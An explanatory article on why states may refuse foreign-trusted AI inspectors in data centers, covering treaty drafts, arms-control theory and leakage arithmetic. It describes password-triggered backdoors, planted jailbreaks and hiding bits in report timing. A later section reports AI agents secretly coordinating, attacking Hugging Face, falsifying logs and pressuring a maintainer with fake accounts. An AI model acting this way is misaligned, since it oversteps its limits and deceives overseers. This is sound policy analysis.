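# Sovereignty and National-Security Objections to Foreign-Trusted AI Inspectors in Data Centers

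## What is a foreign-trusted AI inspector?

A foreign-trusted AI inspector is an AI system that would run in a data center, or connect to one from outside, read records or measurements there, and report whether the operator follows rules that governments have agreed on. "Foreign-trusted" means that a government other than the one whose territory or companies are being inspected also accepts the report as honest. The host state is the one where the data center is located, and the inspecting state is the one that relies on the report. The idea comes from proposals for international agreements, above all between the United States and China, to limit frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. No state has yet formally asked another to admit such an inspector. So far there are a few designs, a draft treaty, and much argument about why governments and AI companies would refuse.

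### What there is to check

An AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. In a training run, thousands of chips process text or other data and adjust the weights a little at each step until the model does its tasks well. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program. Training and inference both happen in data centers, which are large buildings full of specialized chips. Compute is the field's term for the processing power those chips supply.

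*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a draft treaty that would limit the compute used to train AI models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt progress toward AI far smarter than people. The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations (single steps of arithmetic) and require inspectors' approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it, whereas compute can be counted. For scale, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost around $500,000 that year, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second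 at half their peak speed. They would reach the lower threshold in a week and the upper one in two years.

A limit like this is worth little if states have to trust each other to comply. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, explains that a state that holds back while its rival secretly carries on puts itself at a disadvantage, so it may not agree to hold back at all. Cheating would also be hard to detect from a distance. Intelligence services can probably locate a data center with 10,000 or more H100s from its size and power draw, but they can't tell from its existence what the chips are computing, since the same chips can train a new model or serve an old one.

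Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks: confirming that declared uses of compute are what the operator claims and fall within the rules, and confirming that there are no undeclared uses. An inspector inside a data center can do the first, and can help with the second by accounting for all the chips in that building. But the inspector can't help with undeclared data centers. For those, states would have to track chips from the factory onward and rely on ordinary intelligence work.

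Counting operations also becomes insufficient over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall about threefold each year as researchers find better methods. Their draft therefore requires any run above the lower threshold to use only techniques on an approved list. A power meter cannot check which techniques a run uses, so a person or program has to read the code, and most of the disputes over inspectors arise from that requirement.

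### How deep an inspector reaches

The shallowest inspectors are sensors, such as power meters. A power meter records how much electricity a data center uses and when. An analyst can use these readings to estimate how much computing took place and compare the estimate with what the operator declared. It is much harder to tell from the readings what kind of computing it was. In an earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) doubt that power readings alone would be enough to do this if a state were trying to hide something.

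Network cables reveal more. Scher and Thiergart worked through the case of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights that was trained on groups of 128 chips. In ordinary training, every group has to exchange corrections to all the weights with the other groups about every six seconds, which comes to some 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. A group that only answers users' prompts needs to take in about 85 kilobytes of text a second. The two rates differ by a factor of 1.5 million. Newer training methods need less communication, and when Scher and Thiergart made a rough allowance for them, the factor shrank to about 150. A device that measures only the volume of traffic could still tell training from inference at that ratio, without anyone reading code, though further progress in these methods would narrow the gap again. Baker and colleagues describe network taps that would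 copy the traffic itself and check the data passing between chips against the operator's declarations. This data can include the small programs that the chips run, so such a tap, though nominally a sensor, has nearly as much access as someone who reads the code.

The next form of access is read-only access to a company's records, which include its list of computing jobs, its code and its internal messages. An inspector can learn from these what a job was for, which no meter can measure. AI companies already hold most of this material. According to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), most of them record employees' screens and keystrokes and constantly save logs of experiments. But the host keeps the logs and could falsify them, so the inspecting state would want some physical measurement to compare them with.

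Resident human auditors can get around part of that because they can walk the floor, open the racks, question the staff, and notice a locked room that appears in no record. But they also remember what they see, which is a security risk because some of the most valuable secrets in AI are methods short enough to memorize.

The AI inspector proper would read the code and the records, perhaps test the model itself, and report a verdict. Scher and Thiergart describe AI systems that would do a lot of work on sensitive data and release only a result that isn't sensitive. Such a system might have access to everything a human auditor could read, including the model's weights, while the inspecting state receives only "compliant" or "not compliant". It could also watch all the camera footage from a large data center or read all of a company's logs, which nobody has enough trusted people to do.

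An AI inspector is attractive because it might be able to see more of a data center without revealing more about it, whereas every other kind of inspector reveals more as it sees more. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility as "medium" and estimated that development would take another one to four years. They said the system must be competent, trustworthy, and able to withstand attempts to fool it. The first two conditions may conflict, since they warn that a model capable enough for the job may not be trustworthy. The third is hard to meet because of jailbreaks, which are inputs crafted to make a model abandon its rules. A host state that writes the code the inspector reads can also put a jailbreak in that code.

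### What "foreign-trusted" adds

Software that checks a company's logs for rule-breaking is ordinary. The hard part is getting two governments that distrust each other to believe the same report.

The inspecting state has to believe that "compliant" is true, meaning that nobody altered the inspector, swapped it for another program, or fed it a false picture of the data center. Its opponent would be a government with a large budget and full control of the building. AI Frontiers mentions that skeptics expect such an opponent to extract secret keys from chips by physical attack and flip bits with a laser. The host state has to believe that nothing leaves the building except the agreed report, and that the inspector won't falsely report a violation on the inspecting state's behalf.

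Who builds the inspector matters because each side will distrust one trained by the other. The host will suspect a hidden function, and the inspecting state will suspect a back door, such as a model that ignores its rules whenever it meets a certain password. Scher and Thiergart discuss this trick for models that are supposed to obey treaties, but it would work just as well on an inspector. They suggest that the two sides build the inspector together. Testing another country's model properly can require direct access to its weights, and they think it may be hard to trust a foreign government's employees with that access. A jointly built "evaluations bot" might be easier to accept.

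Scher and Thiergart also sketch a smaller scheme, in which country X writes a program that screens the inputs and outputs of country Y's models, and Y agrees to run it. Y can confirm that the program can send back only a short answer, such as "permitted" or "not permitted". But X keeps the program's workings hidden, because otherwise Y could learn how to evade it. Y would have to pass sensitive traffic through a foreign program that it isn't allowed to read. A security service would understandably refuse at first, though engineers may find ways to make this tolerable.

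### The main proposals

The broadest plan is whole-lab inspection, which AI Frontiers published as a guest commentary on August 5, 2026. American and Chinese inspectors would get broad physical access to each other's frontier AI companies and read-only access to internal communications, work logs, code and data on chip use. They would see about as much as a company's own head of information security but could not operate anything. They could identify the jobs that use the most compute and ask whether these are research into stronger models. They could also limit how long AI agents work unattended, compare a model before and after post-training (the training that follows the main run), and block its release if its abilities had grown too much. To find hidden projects, auditors would compare chip makers' production and sales records with the compute in declared projects, then check satellite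 images and electricity use for any compute not accounted for.

The plan is deliberately low-tech. AI Frontiers argues that a deal need not wait for tools that protect secrets perfectly, and responds to the worry about trade secrets by saying that states can already steal them. It covers the use of AI in one sentence, which suggests that inspectors might direct a company's own AI agents, or "trusted external AIs", to search company data for possible violations that people would then review. Using the company's own agents looks weak, because a Chinese official has little reason to believe an American company's agent when it reports no violations by that company. The external AI would be a foreign-trusted inspector in the full sense, but AI Frontiers doesn't explain how both governments would come to trust it.

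MIRI's draft treaty has much more legal detail. Under Article IV, an operator planning a run between the two thresholds must report it in advance to a joint technical body and give that body's staff supervised access to all the training code and data. The run may start only after on-site inspectors representing the United States and China both approve it in writing. The inspectors may not take away any data or storage devices. However, the same article requires the host to give the technical body copies of the model on request, including the finished one, and Article X requires that body to share everything relevant to compliance with Washington and Beijing, unfiltered. On a plain reading, a rival could therefore receive a model's weights even though its inspectors may not remove any data themselves. Models in this range would be small by frontier standards, so the loss would matter less,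 but a government lawyer would surely strike out this clause among the first.

Article VII would require continuous on-site checks of any cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s. The listed methods are human inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, mechanisms on the chips themselves, declarations by the operator, and reruns of declared work to see whether the results match. If these can't give enough assurance, the chips must be switched off. Sites that matter for national security could get more automated checks and fewer visits by foreigners. The list doesn't include AI inspectors, but it is open-ended, and the provision for sensitive sites is the obvious place to add them.

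Article IX provides for interviews with researchers and for embedded auditors, supplied by the United States and China, in high-risk organizations such as former AI research companies. In the version of *Article IX* on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, which accompanies a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, the auditors come from an international agency instead. A host may find an international civil servant much easier to admit than an employee of its main rival, but the rival may find the civil servant's reports less convincing. Article X allows up to twenty challenge inspections a year in any one country, with access to a suspected site within 24 hours. These inspections need the consensus of an Executive Council that would at first consist of the United States and China, so each could veto a search of its own sites.

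The AI inspector is less developed than any of these plans. Scher and Thiergart call AI-enabled verification "under-explored" and observe that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Negotiators could turn to human inspectors with wide access now, but those are what a host state would fear most. An AI inspector might be easier to accept, but it still has to be built, and then both sides have to trust it.

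### How embedded evaluators differ

In 2026, American AI companies began to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with lasting access to a company, much like an employee's. These evaluators are easily confused with treaty inspectors. Anthropic announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started to receive such access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI followed in November with a pilot involving four organizations (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

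Companies invite these evaluators, who answer to no foreign government, so the standards for them concern independence from the company. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum signed by more than 100 people, asks that no AI company own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on what it finds. Even if METR met every condition, an official in Beijing could still see it as an American organization under American law.

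### The objections

Some of the objections come from the people who want inspectors. Scher and colleagues count the leaking of sensitive information among the costs of their own plan, and they expect that armed forces and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring of their data centers at all. Since no government has yet had to answer a formal request, most of the list is prediction:

- An inspector could spy, by copying weights or methods or by mapping a site's defenses for a later attack.
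- Data centers may also do military and intelligence work, which an inspector could expose even without looking for it.
- Companies could lose trade secrets to foreign competitors.
- A government may refuse on grounds of sovereignty to let a rival judge, or even veto, what happens on its own soil.
- A treaty may fail at ratification, or domestic law may not allow the searches and disclosures that it calls for.

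## What could a rival learn or steal through an inspector?

A host state that keeps every rule can still have good reason to fear an inspector. The access that would prove its compliance could also show a rival where it is weak, or let the rival copy something valuable. Political scientists call this the transparency–security trade-off. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models it mathematically and compares the model with three periods of arms negotiations.

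### Why an honest state may refuse

Coe and Vaynman ask why rival states rarely agree to limit military spending. States spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, and two rivals could keep the same balance of power if both agreed to spend less. The usual explanation, that each fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete. A state can remove that fear by letting its rival look wherever it likes, so something must be stopping it from doing so.

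The model has two states, A and B. B can build up its arms, and A wants to prevent that. In each round, A either makes B an offer on the issue in dispute or takes costly action, which could be war, sanctions or an arms build-up. B chooses whether to open itself to monitoring, whether to accept the offer, and whether to invest in new weapons. Investing costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it succeeds, everybody can see the weapons. If it fails, A still notices the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when B is open to monitoring.

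Under a deal, A makes more generous offers and B does not arm. Suppose first that A watches only from outside, with satellites and spies. B will then keep its side of the deal if

δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

S is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race, and G is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than under punishment. The factor δ, which is below 1, makes later gains count for less than present ones. The left side is what B risks by cheating, which is the savings multiplied by the chance that the cheating is detected. The right side is B's expected gain from cheating. Better monitoring raises τ and therefore the left side. B will cheat if the chance of detection is below a certain minimum, called the transparency requirement. Inspectors are unnecessary if satellites and spies can meet this requirement.

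If they can't, B has to let A in, and a second condition applies. What A sees may help it in a war or an arms race, for example by showing that a base is badly defended. If A learns enough, it will do better by breaking the deal and exploiting the information than by keeping its word. B can therefore safely allow only a certain maximum openness, and a deal with inspectors is possible only if the minimum lies below that maximum. If inspections revealed only whether B was complying, there would be no maximum, and Coe and Vaynman prove that the two states could then always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

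In Coe and Vaynman's model, the obstacle to inspection is that the inspecting state cannot credibly promise not to use what it learns, rather than that the host might be dishonest. The article's appendix adds that when there is no deal, the would-be host stays closed because openness would hurt it in a fight, not because it wants to hide its arming, which the other state already expects.

How bad the trade-off is depends on how closely inspectors have to look and what other secrets are in the same place. Coe and Vaynman also assume in their model that no innocent state is ever accused. They say occasional false alarms would not change their results much, but frequent ones would make a deal harder to sustain, because a state could keep the rules and still be punished. An AI inspector that often mistook ordinary work for a violation would have this effect.

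The model is probably too optimistic for AI in assuming that A's advantage disappears when B closes its doors again. That assumption is roughly right for a guard schedule, which the host can change the next day. But while an inspector who visits a missile factory leaves only with knowledge about missiles, someone who copies an AI system's weights has the system itself, and expelling them doesn't undo that.

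### The historical evidence

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is the most striking of the three cases because it had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programs by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

The United States had little chance of learning the truth about Iraq's weapons programs from outside. Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear program before the 1991 Gulf War, and parts of its weapons work came to light only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Inspectors therefore needed to see Saddam's palaces and the offices of the Special Security Office, which was responsible for concealing the weapons programs. But the same office also protected Saddam, and the United States was covertly helping his opponents to overthrow him. Almost all the visits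 that Iraq obstructed were to such sites, and on captured tapes Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to inspectors would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. A government that turns away an AI inspector should expect its rival to conclude that it is hiding something, whether or not it is.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships by treaty but couldn't agree on any limits for armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so countries could check compliance through spies and newspapers. Civilian aircraft factories could switch quickly to making bombers, so limits on air forces would have required inspectors. Britain refused inspections because it wanted to hide its weakness. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover that some stocks of war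 material were "dangerously low". Britain had guaranteed France's security, and the French would have stopped relying on the guarantee if they had learned of the shortages. A country with less compute than its rivals believe would have a similar reason to keep inspectors out.

American and Soviet officials understood the trade-off from the start of the Cold War. CIA analysts wrote in 1951 that more thorough inspection would make it harder for the Soviets to hide things but would put more American secrets at risk. Talks on an arms freeze failed in 1964, and similar talks succeeded some years later, once satellites had made it possible to check compliance from above. Both sides accepted inspectors in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but only after they had dropped inspections anywhere at any time, which American policymakers had proposed and then decided they couldn't accept.

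Coe and Vaynman chose the cases, which limits how much they prove. Their figure of almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries counts all the spending in those arms races, most of which might have happened anyway. The British and American papers are good evidence, though, because officials were writing privately about what they feared inspectors would see. The Soviet evidence fits the theory less well, because in the mid-1980s the political leadership in Moscow decided that its generals had opposed inspection largely to hide waste and incompetence, and it dropped the objection. A security service that warns about an inspector may therefore be right about the danger or may be protecting itself.

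According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), political uncertainty at home, such as a change of leader, can sometimes make arms control between enemies possible.

### An illustration with numbers

An invented example shows how the two limits can leave room for a deal or rule one out. Suppose a host would gain 60 points from a secret training run that nobody notices and would lose 40 if its rival found out. Cheating stops paying when the chance of detection reaches 60 percent, since 0.4 × 60 equals 0.6 × 40. Suppose also that the agreement is worth 30 points to the host, so that it will accept a security cost of up to 30. (In Coe and Vaynman's model the upper limit comes from the rival's temptation to exploit what it sees. Counting the host's loss directly is simpler and works in much the same way.)

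The table compares two data centers. One does only commercial training, while the other shares its chips and staff with unrelated secret work. All the values are made up.

| What the inspecting state can see | Chance of detecting a secret run | Security cost, commercial site | Security cost, mixed site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only what satellites and spies show | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Power readings | 35% | 2 | 5 |
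| Volume of network traffic | 55% | 5 | 15 |
| Job records and code | 75% | 15 | 45 |
| Everything, including weights | 95% | 40 | 90 |

At the commercial site, one level of access satisfies both sides. If inspectors can read job records and code, they have a 75 percent chance of detecting cheating, and the host loses 15 points, half of the 30 the agreement is worth to it. No level of access works at the mixed site. The host could accept traffic readings, but inspectors would catch cheating too rarely with them, and the host would lose more than 30 points under any better option. Both governments could therefore be sincere and still find no agreement they would both accept.

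Changing the terms can make inspection workable at the mixed site. If the host would lose 60 points on discovery instead of 40, a 50 percent chance of detection would be enough, so traffic readings would suffice. Engineers might also find a way to check records and code so that the host loses 25 points rather than 45, or the host could move the secret work to another building. In real negotiations the two sides would also disagree about the numbers. The inspecting state would doubt that its chance of detection was 75 percent, and the host's security service would be inclined to assign a high loss, such as 90 points, to almost any check.

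### What there is to take

Baker and colleagues say models, data and code are the information that verification most needs to protect, and warn that verification without adequate restraint could compromise secrets. These secrets differ enormously in size, which greatly affects how they could leak.

An inspector with an unwatched network connection could steal a model with one trillion weights in an afternoon. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. An ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second could send it out in about four and a half hours, and a connection ten times faster would need less than half an hour. Engineers can often compress weights to half a byte each without losing much quality, which would cut the time on the slower connection to 67 minutes.

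By the same arithmetic, a host that controls the connection can greatly slow the theft of a model. If the inspector can send data only through a one-megabit-per-second channel, sending the full model takes about 185 days, and the compressed one 46. If the inspector can send only one yes or no each day, the full model takes about 44 billion years. The weights may be the most valuable thing in the building, but their size also makes them the easiest to keep there, provided the host knows about every channel through which data can leave.

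Algorithmic secrets are much harder to contain. An expert might describe a better training method in 300 characters, which would compress to perhaps 600 bits. A search at the door wouldn't find that in a human inspector's memory, and narrowing an AI inspector's reporting channel doesn't help much either. If the AI could hide one extra bit a day in its reports, such as in their timing, it would leak the whole description in less than two years, or in two months at ten bits a day. The theft would also have a longer effect than the loss of a single model, which newer models soon overtake, because a rival can use a stolen method in every model it trains until something better replaces it.

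User data is larger by comparison, though still much smaller than weights. At Scher and Thiergart's rate of 85 kilobytes a second, a group of 128 chips takes in about seven gigabytes of prompts a day, which a one-gigabit connection could transmit in about a minute. People type business plans, unpublished code and medical questions into these systems, and officials use them too, so an intelligence agency might well value a year of prompts more than the model itself.

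An inspector that reads code to check training methods will also find flaws in the software, including the software that protects the data center. The inspecting state could store a description of a flaw, which takes only a few lines, and use it in an attack years later. The host might never connect the attack with the inspection, because reading code for a treaty looks exactly like reading it for weaknesses.

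An inspector could also learn where the site is vulnerable. Satellite images already show the substations and cooling equipment outside, but not which pump has no spare, when the guards change, or how long the chips take to restart after a power failure. An inspector with access to the cameras and maintenance records would learn all of this through ordinary work, and it would be useful to anyone planning sabotage. Coe and Vaynman have this sort of information in mind, since most of its value to a rival lies in a future conflict.

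### What an AI inspector reads

Human inspectors read slowly, get tired and forget most of what they see, which gives the host some protection. An AI inspector removes much of that protection, partly because it can read far more. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of the company's own records for cases in which its models had reached the internet during tests. A first scan covered about 481 million transcripts, the logs of what a model wrote and did, and Anthropic's model Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan had flagged. A person who spent ten minutes on each flagged transcript would need more than 750 working years.

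An earlier, quicker AI search missed a set of transcripts, and so missed one of the four serious incidents that Anthropic eventually found. This makes negotiation harder, because the host has to assume that the inspector will read and understand everything, while the inspecting state can't count on it to do so.

### Does better analysis find more cheating or more secrets?

An inspector may also infer things that nobody showed it. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues that better AI analysis increases both detection and unwanted inference. He considers an agreement in which the United States and China declare, and allow monitoring of, every training run above a certain size.

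To check such a declaration, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are, and what traffic passes between them. The answers would also show how quickly the country could mobilize its compute and where the bottlenecks are. Even a series of bare confirmations could reveal when and how often a company runs experiments, especially when combined with satellite images, job advertisements and published papers. The inspecting state can also keep the data, so a host has to consider what its rival's AI systems might infer from it in five years as well as now.

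Daley borrows a comparison between missile silos and fermenters from *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), which studies how technology with both civilian and military uses affects cooperation between states. A silo is large, immobile and easy to recognize. A fermenter could be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of unrelated trade secrets. A large training cluster is as easy to find as a silo, but determining what it is being used for is almost as hard as determining what a fermenter is making.

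Daley describes a feedback loop. A host that fears its data will reveal more than it intends will hand over less, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which make the host more afraid. Better analysis might recover some of the lost ability to detect violations, but it also makes every piece of data more revealing, so a stronger monitor could make agreement harder.

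This argument isn't based on measurement, and the made-up numbers above show where it can fail. Suppose better analysis raises the chance of detection from traffic volume at the mixed site from 55 to 65 percent, which is now enough. A deal becomes possible if the host's security loss rises from 15 to 25 points, but not if it rises to 35. Both outcomes fit the claim that detection and inference increase together. Whether better analysis helps depends on how much each increases, which nobody has measured for data centers.

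An agreement also adds risk only if its data help rivals learn more than they otherwise would. Rivals will study satellite images and job advertisements whether or not anyone signs, and they will get better at it. But treaty data would be authentic and precisely dated, so a rival could use them to correct all its other estimates. This might make the data far more valuable than they would be alone.

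The historical record is mixed on whether better technology increases detection more than it exposes secrets. Better satellites made agreements easier because the superpowers could check each other without anyone going inside. For the 1987 missile treaty, American engineers devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. This sensor increased detection much more than it exposed secrets.

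How much a rival could learn therefore depends largely on where the analysis takes place. If raw readings go to Washington or Beijing, Daley is probably right, because the people who check them for compliance can also search them for anything else. An AI inspector could instead analyze the readings inside the host's building and send out only an answer. Better analysis would then improve the answers without necessarily giving the rival more information. Daley accepts that this is possible on a small scale, citing work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but doubts that anyone has shown it for a whole system facing a hostile state.

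Harack, Trager and colleagues are more hopeful in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They call the trade-off the central political challenge for some AI agreements, and they assume that treaties may have to cover even very sensitive uses of AI. But they expect that, after a few years of serious work, states could verify rules for data centers using special hardware and a jointly checked data center that runs the sensitive calculations.

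### Who else might be giving the inspector orders?

Keeping the analysis inside the building protects the host only if the inspector can be trusted not to leak what it sees. Coe and Vaynman discuss a third party that would see everything and reveal only whether the host complies. In principle, such a monitor would remove the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting the host's secrets. But a state may fear that the monitor is biased or that an adversary has penetrated it, as the United States reportedly did with the UN inspectors in Iraq. Both fears apply to an AI inspector, which is a monitor of this kind.

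The inspector's makers could use a back door triggered by a password against the host, which might test the inspector for months without finding the password. Reading the weights wouldn't rule out a back door either, because there is still no reliable way to find every hidden purpose in a large model. Hosts know roughly what a human spy can carry and how spies behave, but they have much less experience with software that can read a billion lines of logs and hide ten bits of information in a report.

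Besides the host, a third party or another AI system could plant a jailbreak in the material the inspector reads. An inspector that both governments had built and tested in good faith might therefore follow someone else's instructions.

### When AI agents misbehave

An AI system can do things its operators never wanted without anyone having corrupted it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, with a set of hacking exercises, and meant to keep them apart. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of the agents discovered a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the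 exercises were scored. Agents joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside their task.

The agents that first looked for ways to cheat had usually been given an unsolvable exercise by mistake. This is worrying for inspection because a treaty might ask an inspector to establish that a data center hides no forbidden work, which may also be impossible. The agents also researched how to falsify their own records. Wijk and colleagues found false passages, all small, in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. A host would naturally plan to supervise an AI inspector through its logs, but those logs might be unreliable.

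The three researchers spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI also let them quote only thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI set these conditions for researchers it had invited, so it would be unlikely to offer easier ones to inspectors trusted by Beijing.

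A second incident occurred that July during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. The institute asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in nine of the 43 runs. In the worst case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm.

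The institute had deliberately made these tests unusually permissive by turning on internet access and turning off the model's safeguards against hacking. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) notes that the model had no instruction to stay off the internet. In August the institute didn't yet know whether the model had understood that its actions were real.

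Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, later replayed the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. An inspector that can recognize a forbidden action when asked might therefore still take it while working.

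Souly, Kirk and colleagues found evidence on the other side. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, they tested whether four earlier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company, and found no confirmed case. That setting is closer to an inspector's situation than a hacking exercise is. Anthropic also searched its 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents of unauthorized access and nothing else as serious. Most of those transcripts probably came from models with no way to reach the outside world, so the low number reflects the barriers as much as the models' behavior. It is still somewhat reassuring, because an inspector would work behind barriers too.

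None of these models was working as an inspector. The ones that attacked real systems were doing hacking exercises without their usual safeguards, whereas an inspector could have its safeguards on, read-only access, and no connection to the outside except for its report. These barriers should reduce the danger considerably, but it is less clear how far a host can rely on them. After the Hugging Face attack, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that AI companies could no longer guarantee that their agents would stay inside test environments. A treaty inspector would also have to be good at finding what skilled people had hidden in computer systems, and a model that can do that is likely to be good at breaking into them too.

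If an inspector entered a part of the network it wasn't authorized to access, the host couldn't easily tell whether it had malfunctioned or followed orders, and the inspecting state would call it a malfunction either way. The host's security service would probably assume espionage, so a single software error could end the agreement even if neither government had broken it.

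## Can military AI work be kept out of an inspector's sight?

Even an AI inspector with no back door or hidden orders would worry a defense ministry. If a tenth of a data center's computing is secret military work, the inspector must either report that it can't explain that tenth or mislead the inspecting state by keeping quiet. The amount of unexplained computing would itself be informative, since a rival that saw it double within a week might guess that the host was preparing an operation.

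With more access, the inspector could learn which models the armed forces use, for what, and where those models fail. A potential adversary would want to know, for example, what camouflage confuses the software that analyzes a country's drone video. Defense ministries also dislike giving outsiders the power to interrupt their work, and MIRI's draft treaty would require a host to switch off any chips that inspectors couldn't check well enough.

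These problems would mostly go away if military AI work used separate models in separate buildings. In the United States, this work is only partly housed in separate buildings, and it uses the same models as civilian work.

### What the Pentagon shares with commercial AI

In July 2025 the Department of Defense signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of the paperwork, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to intelligence and combat, and these became the basis of the AI tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks.

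The number of suppliers has since grown. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies that will deploy AI on those classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover two security grades, Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 handles information classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

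The Pentagon also runs GenAI.mil, an AI portal for everyday work. It had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). It began with Google's Gemini. The portal added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT in August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). American soldiers and consumers therefore use versions of the same models.

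Anthropic is missing from the list of eight because it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded early in 2026 by designating the company a supply-chain risk, and then had to remove its models, which had been the first on classified networks. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said in September that the removal was about 90 percent complete and that he expected to finish it that month. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, were still unsure in late October whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, though most of the reports of difficulty they link to are from March. Either way, the armed forces needed more than half a year to replace one commercial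 supplier.

The lawsuit that followed gives a good idea of how the Pentagon would receive a foreign inspector. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026), a month after another judge had struck down a parallel one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, took seriously the Defense Secretary's fear that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and make important operations fail. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026), and as of November 20 the court had not decided whether it would (Morse, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Whatever the outcome, the Pentagon is unlikely to accept conditions on military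 AI that Beijing helps enforce, since it blacklisted an American company for setting such conditions.

The hardware used for military AI is more separate from commercial work than the models are. Amazon opened a cloud region (a group of data centers that customers use as one) for top-secret American work in 2014 and another for secret work in 2017, both cut off from the public internet. Amazon's main competitors sell similar services. An inspector in one of Amazon's ordinary data centers wouldn't come across this work. But companies generally train a model once, on commercial machines, and adapt copies for different customers. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". A model adapted to refuse less is likely to keep many of the original's weaknesses, so an inspector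 that studied the commercial version would learn something about the military one.

### Military-civil fusion in China

In China, the overlap between civilian and military work is official policy. Xi Jinping declared military-civil fusion a national strategy in 2015, and in 2017 he became chairman of a commission to direct it. The strategy aims to move technology, people and facilities in both directions between civilian industry and the armed forces.

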